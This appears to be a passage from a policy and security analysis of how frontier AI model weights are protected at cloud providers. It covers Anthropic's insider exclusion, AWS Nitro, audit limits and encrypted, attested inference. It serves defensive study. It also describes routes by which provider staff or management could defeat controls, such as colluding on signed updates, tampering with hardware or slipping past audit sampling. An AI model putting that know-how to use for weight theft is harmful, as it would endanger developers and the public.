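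Karnofsky replied that the attack Habryka described was out of scope, and that the May 14 update made this clear. He searched for "insider risk" and found a definition by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, that he thought was closer to his reading. He also argued that people with authorised access form a natural category because protecting against them is hard for similar reasons wherever they work. In his view, extra protection brings limited benefit because the company already has selfish reasons to keep the group small and vetted. He accepted that his reading might be the idiosyncratic one.

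His argument about vetting works less well for a provider. Anthropic can choose and dismiss its own engineers, but Amazon chooses the technicians who work for it. Amazon has reasons to screen them, including its reputation with other customers, but those reasons don't protect Anthropic when a senior Amazon executive gives the order.

Habryka also argued that the broad reading leads to an absurd result. If a provider's executives are insiders, he wrote, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of rival companies, ask them politely not to use them, and still comply with its policy. This argument goes too far, because the same standard required access controls, which Anthropic said it expected to include minimising and monitoring access to the weights. Sending the weights to a competitor would be hard to reconcile with those controls, even if the competitor's chief executive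 were an excluded attacker.

### How many people the exclusion covers

Habryka understood the broad reading to exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people. He and the people he asked had expected 50 to 100 to be excluded. Neither figure comes from a staff list, so the two figures show only how far apart the readings could be.

The difference matters because the risk grows with the number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting theft in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one attempt that year is then about 0.7% with 75 people and about 22% with 2,500. Anthropic's claim that the excluded group hardly affects the risk is therefore much easier to accept if the group has 75 people than if it has 2,500.

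Karnofsky disputed the larger figure. He thought more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition, and he didn't think thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation didn't matter, because thieves act without it. The footnote refers to access to "systems that process model weights", and he thought data-centre executives plainly had that access because they could more or less walk up to the machines.

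Karnofsky then clarified that he had been associating "sophisticated insider" with authorised access to the weights. Even after asking around, he wasn't sure why the policy used the other wording. In his last comment in the thread, he said he thought of the attackers in scope as including employees at partner organisations "who have physical access to machines but not authorized access to weights".

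There are then at least three readings, which have different consequences for people at the provider.

| Person at the provider | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders | Partners' staff are insiders too, and access to the systems makes them sophisticated | Partners' staff are insiders too, and authorised access to the weights makes them sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician who services the racks and has no login | In scope when working for a listed group, such as a criminal gang | Out of scope if physical access counts as access, otherwise in scope | In scope |
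| Data-centre manager who can request access to the hosts | In scope when working for a listed group | Out of scope | In scope, unless authorised to access the weights |
| Chief executive who orders a theft | In scope, as the head of a corporate espionage team | Probably out of scope, since the executive could obtain access on request | In scope, unless authorised to access the weights |

Under the first reading, none of the listed groups quite fits a technician who steals the weights alone, out of greed or a grudge. That person isn't an Anthropic employee and may not belong to any gang or espionage team. The general promise to withstand "most attackers" presumably still applies, but Habryka's reading doesn't make the policy as tidy as he suggests.

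The second reading depends heavily on what "access" means. A technician who can pull a drive out of a server has physical access to it, but many security teams use "access" to mean an account and a set of permissions. In that narrower sense, a technician without a login counts as a basic insider, whom Anthropic promised to stop.

The third reading demands the most protection against a provider's staff, because it extends Anthropic's promise to most of the people Habryka was worried about. The dispute then becomes about whether Anthropic is actually protected against these people, rather than about what a word means. Karnofsky had the impression that it was highly protected, but added that this wasn't his call and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought such protection unlikely. He assumed that most data-centre managers and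 executives had no authorised access, and concluded that Anthropic was breaking its policy on Karnofsky's own reading.

According to Habryka, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied briefly that the May 14 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concerns in the post. That holds only if a provider's executives count as sophisticated insiders, in which case the promise never covered them and there was no breach. But if Karnofsky's last comment is right, the promise does cover an executive without authorised access, and the update doesn't address the concern. Clinton's and Karnofsky's answers are compatible only if the executives all have authorised access to Claude's weights. Habryka found that hard to believe, and it would also be alarming, since all three companies train their own models.

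Anthropic could also have argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are among the richest companies in the world, fell under the policy's exclusion of about ten non-state actors with state-level resources. Habryka rejected this defence for three reasons: governments wouldn't be backing the theft, it wouldn't need new attacks on unknown flaws, and a list that included Amazon and Google couldn't stop at about ten. His second reason is weak because Anthropic described these actors by what they are "capable of developing", whether or not a particular theft would require it. All three companies employ researchers who find unknown flaws in software, so they arguably fit the description. Excluding them also fits the purpose of the exclusion, because stealing Claude would hardly improve Google's ability to build a biological weapon. The number ten remains a problem for this defence, as does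 the plain promise to withstand corporate espionage teams, which a reader would naturally take to include those of the largest technology companies.

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would also resolve unintentional ambiguities in the policy by following the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive, and would aim to clarify the text in the next update. This rule let Anthropic's officers decide what "insider" meant, but it didn't change what outsiders had reasonably understood from the text. Habryka estimated a 75% chance that a neutral third party would agree with his interpretation.

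Karnofsky and Habryka disagreed less than they appeared to. Karnofsky said that at the current level of AI capability he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and that theft by a provider didn't add much to that risk. Habryka thought it "a fine call to make" for Anthropic not to try to defend against its major US competitors, but he wanted Anthropic to admit this in its policy.

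### What Anthropic has disclosed about its controls

Anthropic's account of activating ASL-3 includes a direct statement about providers. In a table that matches security measures to the policy's criteria, Anthropic states that third-party partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and names nine:

- multi-factor authentication
- code review by more than one person
- access based on a person's role
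- integrity verification (checking that nobody has altered the software)
- logical separation
- insider threat protections
- audit logging
- penetration testing
- approval of access to model deployments

This is evidence that Anthropic had thought about providers and their insiders before Habryka's post, but much weaker evidence that the controls work. Anthropic says partners "must implement" the controls, but not which partners have done so, how it checked, or what it would do about a partner that fell short. The partner also operates all nine controls itself, so, like Kasten's compensating controls, they would hinder a lone technician far more than an executive. None of the nine would prevent the machine's owner from reading the weights while the model runs. Anthropic notes that its table leaves out some of its controls, so stronger measures may exist.

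In the same document, Anthropic considered six routes of attack: compromised employee devices, the supply chain, physical attacks, cloud-hosted systems, escalation from limited to greater privileges, and removal of the data. Cloud providers appear under the supply chain, as companies that somebody else might attack. The examples of physical attacks are office break-ins and coercion of employees. A provider could itself use several of these routes to reach the weights, but Anthropic's examples don't include an attack by a provider or one in which someone opens a server in a data centre.

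Anthropic described some of its protections as unfinished. It called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time that removing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. Its next steps included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", which implies that some existed. Employees in security or related work made up 5.2% of its staff, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10% range that its policy anticipated. It said outside auditors had examined its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements, but it did not say what they were.

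Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) later gave a more detailed list, describing ten notable controls in an appendix on weight security. The last column of the table below shows how each control, as described, would apply to a technician who has got hold of a running server at the provider.

| Where the controls act | Controls on Anthropic's list | Likely effect on the technician |
|---|---|---|
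| Anthropic's staff and their devices | Second person's approval; only approved software; hardware security keys; only approved devices; hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts | Little, because the technician doesn't use Anthropic's accounts or laptops |
| Networks and cloud storage | Limits on outgoing data; limits on where weights may be stored; separation between networks; refusal of requests from unapproved network locations | Hinders copying over the network, but not onto a drive |
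| Logs | Central logging with automated detection of unusual activity | Helps only if the theft leaves a trace in logs that Anthropic receives |

These are sensible protections against the attackers who most often break into companies, such as a criminal who steals an engineer's password. But half of them apply to Anthropic's own people and equipment. Anthropic also uses the cloud platform's own tools to enforce its limits on storage, which it calls "cloud-native policy enforcement". Those tools work as long as the platform follows its customer's instructions, so they offer little protection from the company that runs it.

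According to the report, the weights take up several terabytes, which would slow down a thief copying them over the network much more than one copying them onto a drive inside the building.

The weight-security appendix doesn't discuss hosting partners, but the next appendix shows their importance by listing where Anthropic serves each model. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time and one it held to ASL-3, was available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Claude Gov, a separate version for national security work, ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and all its users needed clearances. Anthropic lists the high-security clouds only for Claude Gov, so Kasten's point that the same providers also guard top-secret data doesn't by itself show that the commercial models get the same protection.

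The public version of the report omits the entire appendix just before the one on weight security and part of the description of second-person approval. Anthropic removed both for public safety. The missing material may cover providers. A developer has good reason to withhold the details of its defences, but readers can't give it credit for protections they can't confirm exist.

### What replaced the 2025 promise

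Anthropic rewrote its policy in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. In its post on the new version, Anthropic explained that one company might not be able to achieve the protections it had planned for more capable models alone, and cited RAND's finding that the highest security level was out of reach. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended for the whole industry.

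*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections, including security controls, for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. But Anthropic now describes those protections more loosely. In the *Risk Report*, it says that it found the old lists of required controls "overly rigid" and that the safeguards "aim to be" highly protective against most attackers. This makes it harder to show that Anthropic has broken its commitment than it would be with a list of required controls.

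The rewrite didn't resolve the ambiguity about insiders. Karnofsky had said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point. Three months later, the *Risk Report* still excluded sophisticated insiders, and still defined them as insiders with access to "systems that process model weights". It didn't say whether a provider's staff were insiders, and it didn't adopt Karnofsky's test of authorised access. It did say that the security programme protects against "corporate espionage actors". Someone could therefore repeat the November 2025 argument in almost the same words.

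Anthropic's reason for the exclusion changed. In May 2025, it said that the models didn't warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it said that defending against such insiders, and against the most capable states, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later reason is an admission about Anthropic's defences rather than a judgment about how dangerous the models are, so it would remain true however dangerous the models became.

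This admission matters for providers however "insider" is defined. Anthropic says it can't yet promise to stop its own employees with access, so it probably can't reliably stop people with similar access at another company, whom it doesn't hire, pay or watch. The exception would be a system that hides the weights from everyone who operates the machines, which would protect against both groups. But a developer that had such a system in place everywhere would have less reason to exclude either group from its promises.

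Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". One goal was to start "moonshot" research projects on unprecedented levels of information security. Another was to keep central records of important AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched the moonshot projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The projects won't protect any weights until they produce something Anthropic can install. Anthropic's summaries of versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of the policy, which took effect between April 2 and May 26, mention no change to the exclusion of insiders.

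### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in 2023. The frameworks share a general method, tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, but the three companies may differ in which attackers they promise to withstand and how they treat hosting companies.

OpenAI's public statements show how a developer can avoid the question of insiders. In 2023, OpenAI said that its unreleased weights stayed within OpenAI and Microsoft, which places Microsoft inside the security boundary. The statement concerns only where the weights go, so it gives no assurance against theft by someone at Microsoft. In 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, which would have reduced how much it needed to trust its host. However, that proposal was for future hardware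 and did not describe how OpenAI was running its models at the time.

Google DeepMind belongs to a company that owns data centres. When Google runs Gemini there, it is both developer and provider, so its management has no reason to order the theft of the weights. A technician with a grudge could still steal them, but Google can vet its technicians, set the rules and read the logs. Anthropic, whose Claude models Google also hosts, has none of these advantages. Even if Google protects Gemini extremely well from its own staff, it may have no mechanism that protects Claude from Google.

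Developers' promises are hard to rank. A company that runs everything in its own buildings can make a strong promise about employees without having to secure its weights against outside providers. A company that rents from five providers has to do so before it can make the same promise, and it may look worse only because it has described the harder problem honestly.

### How much weight to give a developer's own account

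A developer's published promise is good evidence of what it promised, and outsiders can hold the company to it. Greenblatt could object to the new footnote because Anthropic had published both versions, and Habryka could argue about corporate espionage teams because Anthropic had named them. Karnofsky concluded from the dispute that the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake, since it's hard to know in advance which protections will matter most. He may be right, but a vaguer policy also gives critics fewer specific commitments and definitions to test.

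Developers' admissions of weakness are more credible than their assurances of security, because a company gains little by falsely claiming a weakness. Anthropic's statement that its current defences can't stop sophisticated insiders is therefore probably true. Its list of controls is less informative, because a company with poor security could publish a very similar list. If, for example, 90% of developers with good protection against providers would publish such a list, and 80% of those with poor protection would too, a reader who initially thought the two equally likely should become only 53% confident that the protection is good. A specific test result that a poorly protected company couldn't produce would be much stronger evidence.

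Outside review could supply that kind of evidence, depending on what the reviewers examine. Under version 2.2, Anthropic planned to commission a third-party review about once a year, but the review covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written a Safeguards Report and sent it to the right people without checking whether a provider's technician could copy the weights.

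Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy added a requirement that, in certain circumstances, expert reviewers without major conflicts of interest receive an unredacted or minimally redacted Risk Report and publish their criticism of Anthropic's reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its current models didn't yet require this, though it was running pilots. In April, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that it consults about the policy, the power to request such a review and approve the reviewers. These reviewers could read the redacted appendix and find out whom Anthropic counts as an insider. But they would need evidence from Amazon, Google and Microsoft to check Anthropic's account of those companies' buildings.

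## What cloud providers' documentation and audits show

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about those data centres from what the providers publish, including who operates the servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude. The provider runs the inference software in some cases, and Anthropic runs it in others.

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells Claude through a managed service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection* guide, after a developer delivers its model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software inside a model deployment account. AWS keeps one such account per developer in each region (a group of data centres in one area) where it offers Bedrock. The Bedrock team owns and operates the accounts. Developers can't enter them or see Bedrock's logs.

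AWS presents this as a privacy measure because it stops the developer from reading what customers type. But it also stops the developer from monitoring its own weights. Anthropic can't log in to a Bedrock server, so it can't check what software is running or read the record of who administered the server unless AWS has privately agreed to share that evidence.

OpenAI is now in the same position on AWS. According to *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS offers the latest GPT models alongside Claude, and AWS's description of deployment accounts applies to every model developer. The evidence for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is weaker. Microsoft lists Azure OpenAI among its own products, which suggests that it runs the service but doesn't show who operates the servers.

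The best evidence about who runs Claude on Google's Vertex AI comes from a customer's question on Microsoft's support forum. *Timeline for Claude in Microsoft Foundry to run on Azure EU infrastructure* (Sondre, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise, in its documentation, that no conversation data is sent to Anthropic when customers use Bedrock or Vertex AI. If Anthropic never receives the conversations, Google probably runs the inference on Vertex AI.

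Microsoft sells Claude through Foundry, its service for building AI applications. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* guide describes two versions, one hosted on Azure and one "hosted on Anthropic", and Anthropic runs the inference in both. AWS customers can also buy a service run by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* guide, AWS handles its logins and billing, while Anthropic manages the servers.

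| Service | Who operates the inference | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | AWS's |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Servers that Anthropic manages |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI | Probably Google | Google's |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Servers that Anthropic manages |
| GPT models on Bedrock | AWS | AWS's |
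| GPT models on Azure | Probably Microsoft | Probably Microsoft's |

Anthropic rents computing power from several companies, so "servers that Anthropic manages" may be in an Amazon or Google data centre. A model "hosted on Anthropic" could therefore be running on firmware that Amazon or Google installed.

A customer may want to keep its data from the model's developer, while the developer may want to keep its weights from the cloud provider. InfoQ (2026) quotes a Reddit user who said their client, a large Dutch bank, doesn't allow Claude through Foundry because of Anthropic's role in handling the data. Bedrock suits a customer like that, but it gives AWS a working copy of the weights.

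### Does a region on the price list hold the weights?

Habryka inferred from the regions where customers could buy Claude that its weights were in many data centres belonging to all three providers. This inference didn't hold for Microsoft when he made it. Anthropic explained in an earlier version of its Foundry guide that Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure during the preview, and that the link with Azure was commercial, for billing and access. Customers could choose a region in Sweden or Germany, but as late as April 2026 a Microsoft forum moderator confirmed that Claude was still running on Anthropic-managed servers.

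Habryka's suspicion that adding Microsoft had exposed Claude to weaker security was therefore premature, unless Anthropic was renting servers from Microsoft to run Claude. The suspicion became relevant in mid-2026, when the Azure-hosted version went on sale. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports from Microsoft's documentation that Azure's machines do everything in this version, from receiving the request to the GPU calculations, so the weights must be on those machines.

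Only some models are available this way. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* names Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 as the first two. Anthropic has since added newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but it offers its Fable and Mythos models in Foundry only on servers it manages itself. The difference could be a security decision, but it could also be a matter of scheduling, since Anthropic says it aims to offer the same models both ways eventually.

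The inference works better for Amazon, because AWS has a deployment account for each developer in every Bedrock region. It is still imperfect, because AWS may run a request in a region other than the one that received it. In its support article *How do I resolve the "AccessDeniedException" error*, AWS tells administrators to permit requests in those destination regions too.

### How the Nitro System keeps administrators out

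AWS's main protection against its own staff is the Nitro System, the hardware and software under every type of virtual server it has introduced since early 2018. On a virtualised server, a program called a hypervisor divides one physical machine among several customers. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, AWS vice president Liguori notes that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system. An administrator with that access can read a customer's memory, including any weights in it. Liguori says Nitro has no equivalent of this full-access "root" user.

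AWS removed the access by moving system control, networking and storage onto separate circuit boards called Nitro cards. These work independently of the main board, which holds the processors and memory. The hypervisor left on the main board does little more than allocate processor time and memory, and it has no command line. A security chip checks the firmware when the machine starts and blocks unauthorised changes to it.

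AWS's other systems can reach the server only by sending commands to the Nitro cards, for example to launch or shut down a virtual machine. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the controller on these cards authenticates every command, checks that the sender has permission and logs it. Maintenance staff must use a similarly restricted set of commands, none of which can return customer data. A rogue administrator, or an outsider who steals an administrator's password, therefore has no command that would read the weights.

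Software updates get onto the server by another route. AWS tests and signs new software, and a deployment service with its own permissions distributes it. The signature lets the server confirm that AWS approved that exact file. A Nitro server runs only signed software, so an employee can't simply install a program that copies memory.

AWS also encrypts the main memory of servers with recent processors, which makes it harder to read data by tapping the memory chips. But during inference the weights are mostly in the accelerators' own memory, which is on separate chips.

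AWS said in a presentation that its limits on operator access are also written into its Service Terms (AWS, 2026). A developer could sue if AWS broke those terms, but it would first have to discover the theft. The terms may not fully cover a developer that supplies a model for AWS to sell, because it isn't an ordinary AWS customer. Its protection presumably depends on the agreement it negotiated with AWS.

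AWS's Nitro system protects whoever rents a virtual machine from the people who run the hardware. In Bedrock, the renter is AWS's own Bedrock team, because it owns the deployment accounts. Nitro can keep the hardware staff away from the model weights, but the Bedrock team chooses the software that loads them.

AWS has tried to close this gap with Mantle, the inference engine that now runs every model on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's December 2025 post *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* says that Mantle has no remote-login tools or consoles, and that all inference software needs a verified signature before deployment. The parts of Mantle that handle weights also use attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software running.

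Attestation could help a developer a lot if the developer received the signed statements and knew what they should contain. AWS doesn't say in the post that it shares them with developers. It promises that no operator can access "customer data" and gives prompts and completions as examples, so the promise is clearer for customers' text than for developers' weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* guide says that AWS may store or review prompts and outputs in limited circumstances, and that zero operator access has exceptions for particular models. These exceptions don't concern weights, but they show that AWS decides what its software can do with the data it handles.

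### What NCC Group reviewed in 2023

AWS commissioned the British security consultancy NCC Group to check its claims about Nitro. Two of its consultants, Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (the German edition of their report), assessed seven claims:

- Staff can't log in to the servers that host customers' virtual machines.
- Administrative commands can't access customer content.
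- Staff can't access content in a server's own storage or on encrypted volumes.
- Staff can't read encrypted network traffic.
- Every administrative command requires authentication and permission.
- AWS logs every administrative command.
- Servers run only tested and signed software, which staff can't install directly.

The consultants concluded that Nitro's design fully supported all seven. They found no alternative way in and no emergency procedure for bypassing the controls. They also described limits on the damage one administrator could do. Permission comes as a short-lived digital token that works only on specified machines, and quotas stop the administrator from misusing it on a very large number of them.

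Redford and Kuan reached these conclusions by interviewing AWS's senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and reading internal design documents on an AWS system. They did no hands-on testing and didn't examine in detail how AWS had built any component. They would have marked a claim as unsupported only if the design failed to achieve it, so a server with a sound design but a serious programming error could have passed. They acknowledged this limit and said they couldn't vouch for the accuracy of what AWS told them.

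The review also left out the components that matter most to someone with physical possession of the machine. Redford and Kuan didn't assess the hypervisor, the Nitro cards, or the firmware and software on those cards. They also excluded the buildings and their physical security, and they either treated resistance to physical attack as out of scope or left it to other projects. The review mostly covered administrative commands and the people allowed to use them.

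Accelerators don't appear in the seven claims or in the consultants' analysis of them. The following year, AWS claimed that Nitro's protection extended to accelerators, and AWSInsider (2024) quotes it as including its own Inferentia and Trainium chips and four families of GPU servers (P4, P5, G5 and G6). AWS also said there that its infrastructure operators must have no ability to access AI model weights. That is the right goal for a developer worried about theft, but NCC Group's review is not evidence that AWS has achieved it on a GPU.

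AWS customers can set up a virtual server that locks out their own administrators, but until September 2025 they had no way to verify that a particular server was configured that way. AWS (2025) then introduced a form of attestation for this, including for servers with GPUs and AI chips. It's useful to a developer that rents the server, but in Bedrock the renter is the Bedrock team, so that team would do the checking.

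The review is also old, published in May 2023 (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*), about two and a half years before AWS described Mantle. The consultants cautioned that their findings applied to the system as it stood during the assessment and gave no assurance about later changes.

### Standing beside the machine

The commenter who cited Amazon's no-login claim against Habryka relied heavily on NCC Group's review. They argued that a competent cloud company can stop even staff in the data hall from bypassing its access controls, and that Habryka had confused being near a machine with having access to it.

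The simplest attacks would fail if AWS built Nitro as designed. A technician who connected a keyboard and screen to a server would have no way to log in, and one who stole a drive would get encrypted data. The technician would also have to get into the building, and AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict controls at the perimeter and entrance. These obstacles would probably stop most dishonest technicians, who are unlikely to have specialised equipment or much time alone with a server.

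But Habryka was describing a team that tampers with the hardware to read its memory, and NCC Group excluded physical attacks, so its review doesn't support the claim the commenter cited it for. The commenter also described the restrictions as tested. According to Redford and Kuan, AWS's internal red team (employees who act as attackers) had tested how well the company detects and responds to suspicious commands, which is different from testing whether someone who tampers with the hardware can get at the weights.

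In its 2026 presentation, AWS said that Nitro's security chip protects against physical attacks as well as unauthorised firmware. To judge this claim, a developer would need to know which attacks AWS tried and what equipment and access the attackers had. Habryka offered no test on a Nitro server. The documents provide good support for AWS's position on logging in, but they don't resolve the dispute about hardware tampering.

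### One employee, several employees, or the company

Nitro's protection is strongest against a single administrator. Its protection against several colluding employees depends on how AWS develops its software. For example, one engineer could write an update that copies weights, a colleague could approve it, and someone else could release it. Redford and Kuan judged that AWS's development process gives malicious administrators and developers no opportunity to slip in unauthorised functions. They didn't say how many people would have to conspire to defeat that process, which an AI developer would want to know.

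AWS also built Nitro to prevent anyone from putting a special patch or software version on one customer's virtual server. A small group of colluding engineers might therefore have to release their altered software much more widely, where more colleagues could notice it.

These software checks offer little protection against AWS itself. A Nitro server checks that AWS signed its software, so it will accept an update that copies weights if AWS's management orders engineers to write one and has it signed in the usual way. Management could also order a new administrative command that reads memory, or drop the rule against special patches. The logs would go to AWS's monitoring staff, who work for the same management.

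| Who wants the weights | Main obstacles | What NCC Group's review covered |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | No login and no command that reads memory | The design, which it supported |
| One technician at the rack | No login, encrypted drives, building security | The login and encryption claims, but no physical attack |
| Several colluding engineers | Review, signing and separate deployment permissions | The design, without a number of conspirators |
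| AWS's management | Staff who refuse, the contract, criminal law | Managers' existing powers, but no decision to change the system |

Redford and Kuan also argued that AWS has no incentive to give its staff access to customer data, and that such access would go against its business goals. This is convincing for a customer's payroll records, which are of little use to Amazon, but less so for the weights of a leading AI model, because Amazon trains its own models. They also assumed that management wants to protect the data, so their argument can't be used to predict what would happen if management wanted to take it.

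Provider-directed theft would still not be easy. Management would need people willing to carry out the order, and AWS's records might preserve the altered code as evidence. But a developer can't judge how strong these obstacles are from Nitro's design.

### What Microsoft and Google offer

Microsoft's role in the Azure-hosted version of Claude is narrower than AWS's role in Bedrock. Anthropic runs the inference, so Microsoft doesn't need its own employees to run the program that loads the weights. Anthropic also stores the service's operational data, such as usage records and safety classifier scores, on its own systems outside Azure. Anthropic might be able to tell from this data that a server had stopped working, but probably not that someone had silently copied the server's memory.

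Microsoft still controls the buildings and the machines. In its announcement, it said the hardware is Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra systems and described how customers can control their own users' access, but it didn't mention what Microsoft's staff can do to the servers. A developer would need to know that to compare Azure with Nitro.

Microsoft and Google sell tools that deal with staff access more generally. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or reject a support engineer's request to see their data. Google's Access Transparency gives customers a log of Google staff's access to their content, and its Access Approval feature lets them refuse access in advance. These tools regulate access that staff can still obtain, whereas AWS claims to have removed the means of access. The tools could stop or expose a support engineer who looks at data they shouldn't, but like Kasten's compensating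 controls, they offer much less protection against a theft that management ordered.

### What security certificates can establish

Cloud companies also point buyers to general certifications, of which SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are the best known. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm compares a company's controls with published criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add other areas such as confidentiality and privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the controls' design on a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, for example by checking that a sample of access requests had the required approvals.

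ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To certify a company, an outside body checks that it has a working system for identifying its risks, choosing controls to reduce them and correcting problems. Certification doesn't show that a particular GPU can withstand a particular attack.

These audits are useful against careless administration and some lone insiders. A Type 2 audit goes further than NCC Group did in one respect, because auditors look for evidence that controls worked in practice. For example, a good auditor has a reasonable chance of finding out that a company forgot to cancel former employees' accounts.

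An audit is unlikely to detect theft directed by the provider itself, because the provider's management describes the system to the auditors and supplies most of the records. Auditors also check only a sample of the records. If they pick 60 of 100,000 access records at random and only one comes from a theft, they have a 0.06% chance of picking it, and they would still have to recognise it as suspicious. If the thieves never created a record, or removed it, the chance is zero.

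The scope of an audit can also mislead a buyer. AWS warns that its SOC and ISO reports don't cover Claude Platform on AWS, and it recommends Bedrock to customers who need that coverage. The reports cover Bedrock because AWS runs it, which is also why AWS has a working copy of the weights there. The coverage therefore doesn't show that the weights are safer in Bedrock.

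## How encrypted, attested inference would keep weights from the host

A provider's management can override any protection that its own staff operate, so a developer who wants to prevent theft ordered by management needs hardware that keeps the weights unreadable even to the machine's owner. A June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic describes how to build an inference service around such hardware. The main component is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a computer whose memory the operating system and its administrators can't read. The design assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the rest of the machine, the network and the storage.

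### One model, from encryption to output

Suppose a developer has finished a model and wants to run it in another company's data centre. Under this design, the process has seven steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and architecture with a data key, encrypts that key with one held in the key management system (KMS), and uploads the encrypted weights to the provider's storage.
2. A program on the provider's machine starts a TEE and loads the inference software into it.
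3. The hardware measures the start-up code, the operating system and the inference software. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that would come out differently if anyone had changed the software.
4. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. The hardware puts the public key and the measurements into an attestation document and signs it.
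5. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of software the developer has approved. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key, and sends it to the TEE.
6. The TEE recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerator.
7. The model answers requests. Its outputs leave the TEE, and the weights stay inside.

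The TEE can communicate only through programs that the provider runs, so the provider handles every message between the TEE and the KMS. The temporary keys make this safe. The provider can copy the KMS's reply but can't read it without the private key. It can't substitute its own public key either, because the hardware's signature covers the original one. If the provider starts an altered program that saves the weights to a drive, the measurements change and the KMS doesn't release the key. The provider can still switch the machine off, so the developer depends on the provider to keep the service running.

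A developer can hide its weights this way without hiding customers' prompts. In one version, the provider decrypts each prompt and passes it to the TEE, so a managed service such as Bedrock could in principle read its customers' text but not the model's weights.

### Where to keep the key

The protection depends heavily on who controls the KMS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for it.

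| Location of the KMS | Who could decrypt the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's cloud | The provider, and anyone who can edit the policy in the developer's cloud account | None in setting it up, which is why it's attractive |
| The developer's own machine | The developer's key administrators, and anyone who takes over that machine | Checking attestation correctly and securing a connection over an outside network |
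| Inside the TEE | Only software running in the TEE | Keeping the key when the TEE has no permanent storage |

Storing the decryption key in the provider's own key management service (KMS) would not keep the weights from the provider, which could bypass the service's policy and decrypt the stored weights without attacking the trusted execution environment (TEE). An outsider who stole the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them this way, with one edit to the policy.

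A KMS on the developer's own machine removes the provider's access to the key. If the developer rents that machine from a second cloud company, that company could use the key to decrypt any weights it obtained. A thief would need help from both companies, or would have to break into both, because the first has the encrypted weights and the second has the key. One of the developer's own key administrators could also add a malicious program to the approved list, and Anthropic has said that it can't yet promise to stop insiders with that kind of access.

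If the KMS runs inside the TEE, the hardware generates the key there, and it never leaves. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. But some TEEs have nowhere to store a key permanently, so the KMS has to run continuously and keep the key in encrypted memory. A power cut could destroy the key, and the developer would need another protected copy of the weights to start again.

The encrypted file is worth guarding in all three arrangements, because a thief can keep it for years in the hope that the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

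### Getting the weights onto the accelerator

The TEEs that cloud companies first offered protected ordinary processors, not accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection.

One option is to use an accelerator with its own trusted execution environment (TEE). The accelerator receives encrypted weights, decrypts them into its private memory, turns off debugging features and signs its own attestation. If it obtains the data key directly, the main processor only passes along encrypted data and doesn't need a TEE. Otherwise, a TEE on the processor decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator, so both chips need one. NVIDIA's GPUs work this second way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server that combines these GPUs with TDX, Intel's technology for encrypting and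 isolating a virtual machine's memory.

The other way is to attach an ordinary accelerator to a TEE on the processor. The processor or the hypervisor stops other software from reaching the accelerator, or the developer treats the whole virtual machine as the TEE. In either case, the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this approach "not airtight". It is particularly weak against the provider's management, which owns the hypervisor and can connect equipment to the machine.

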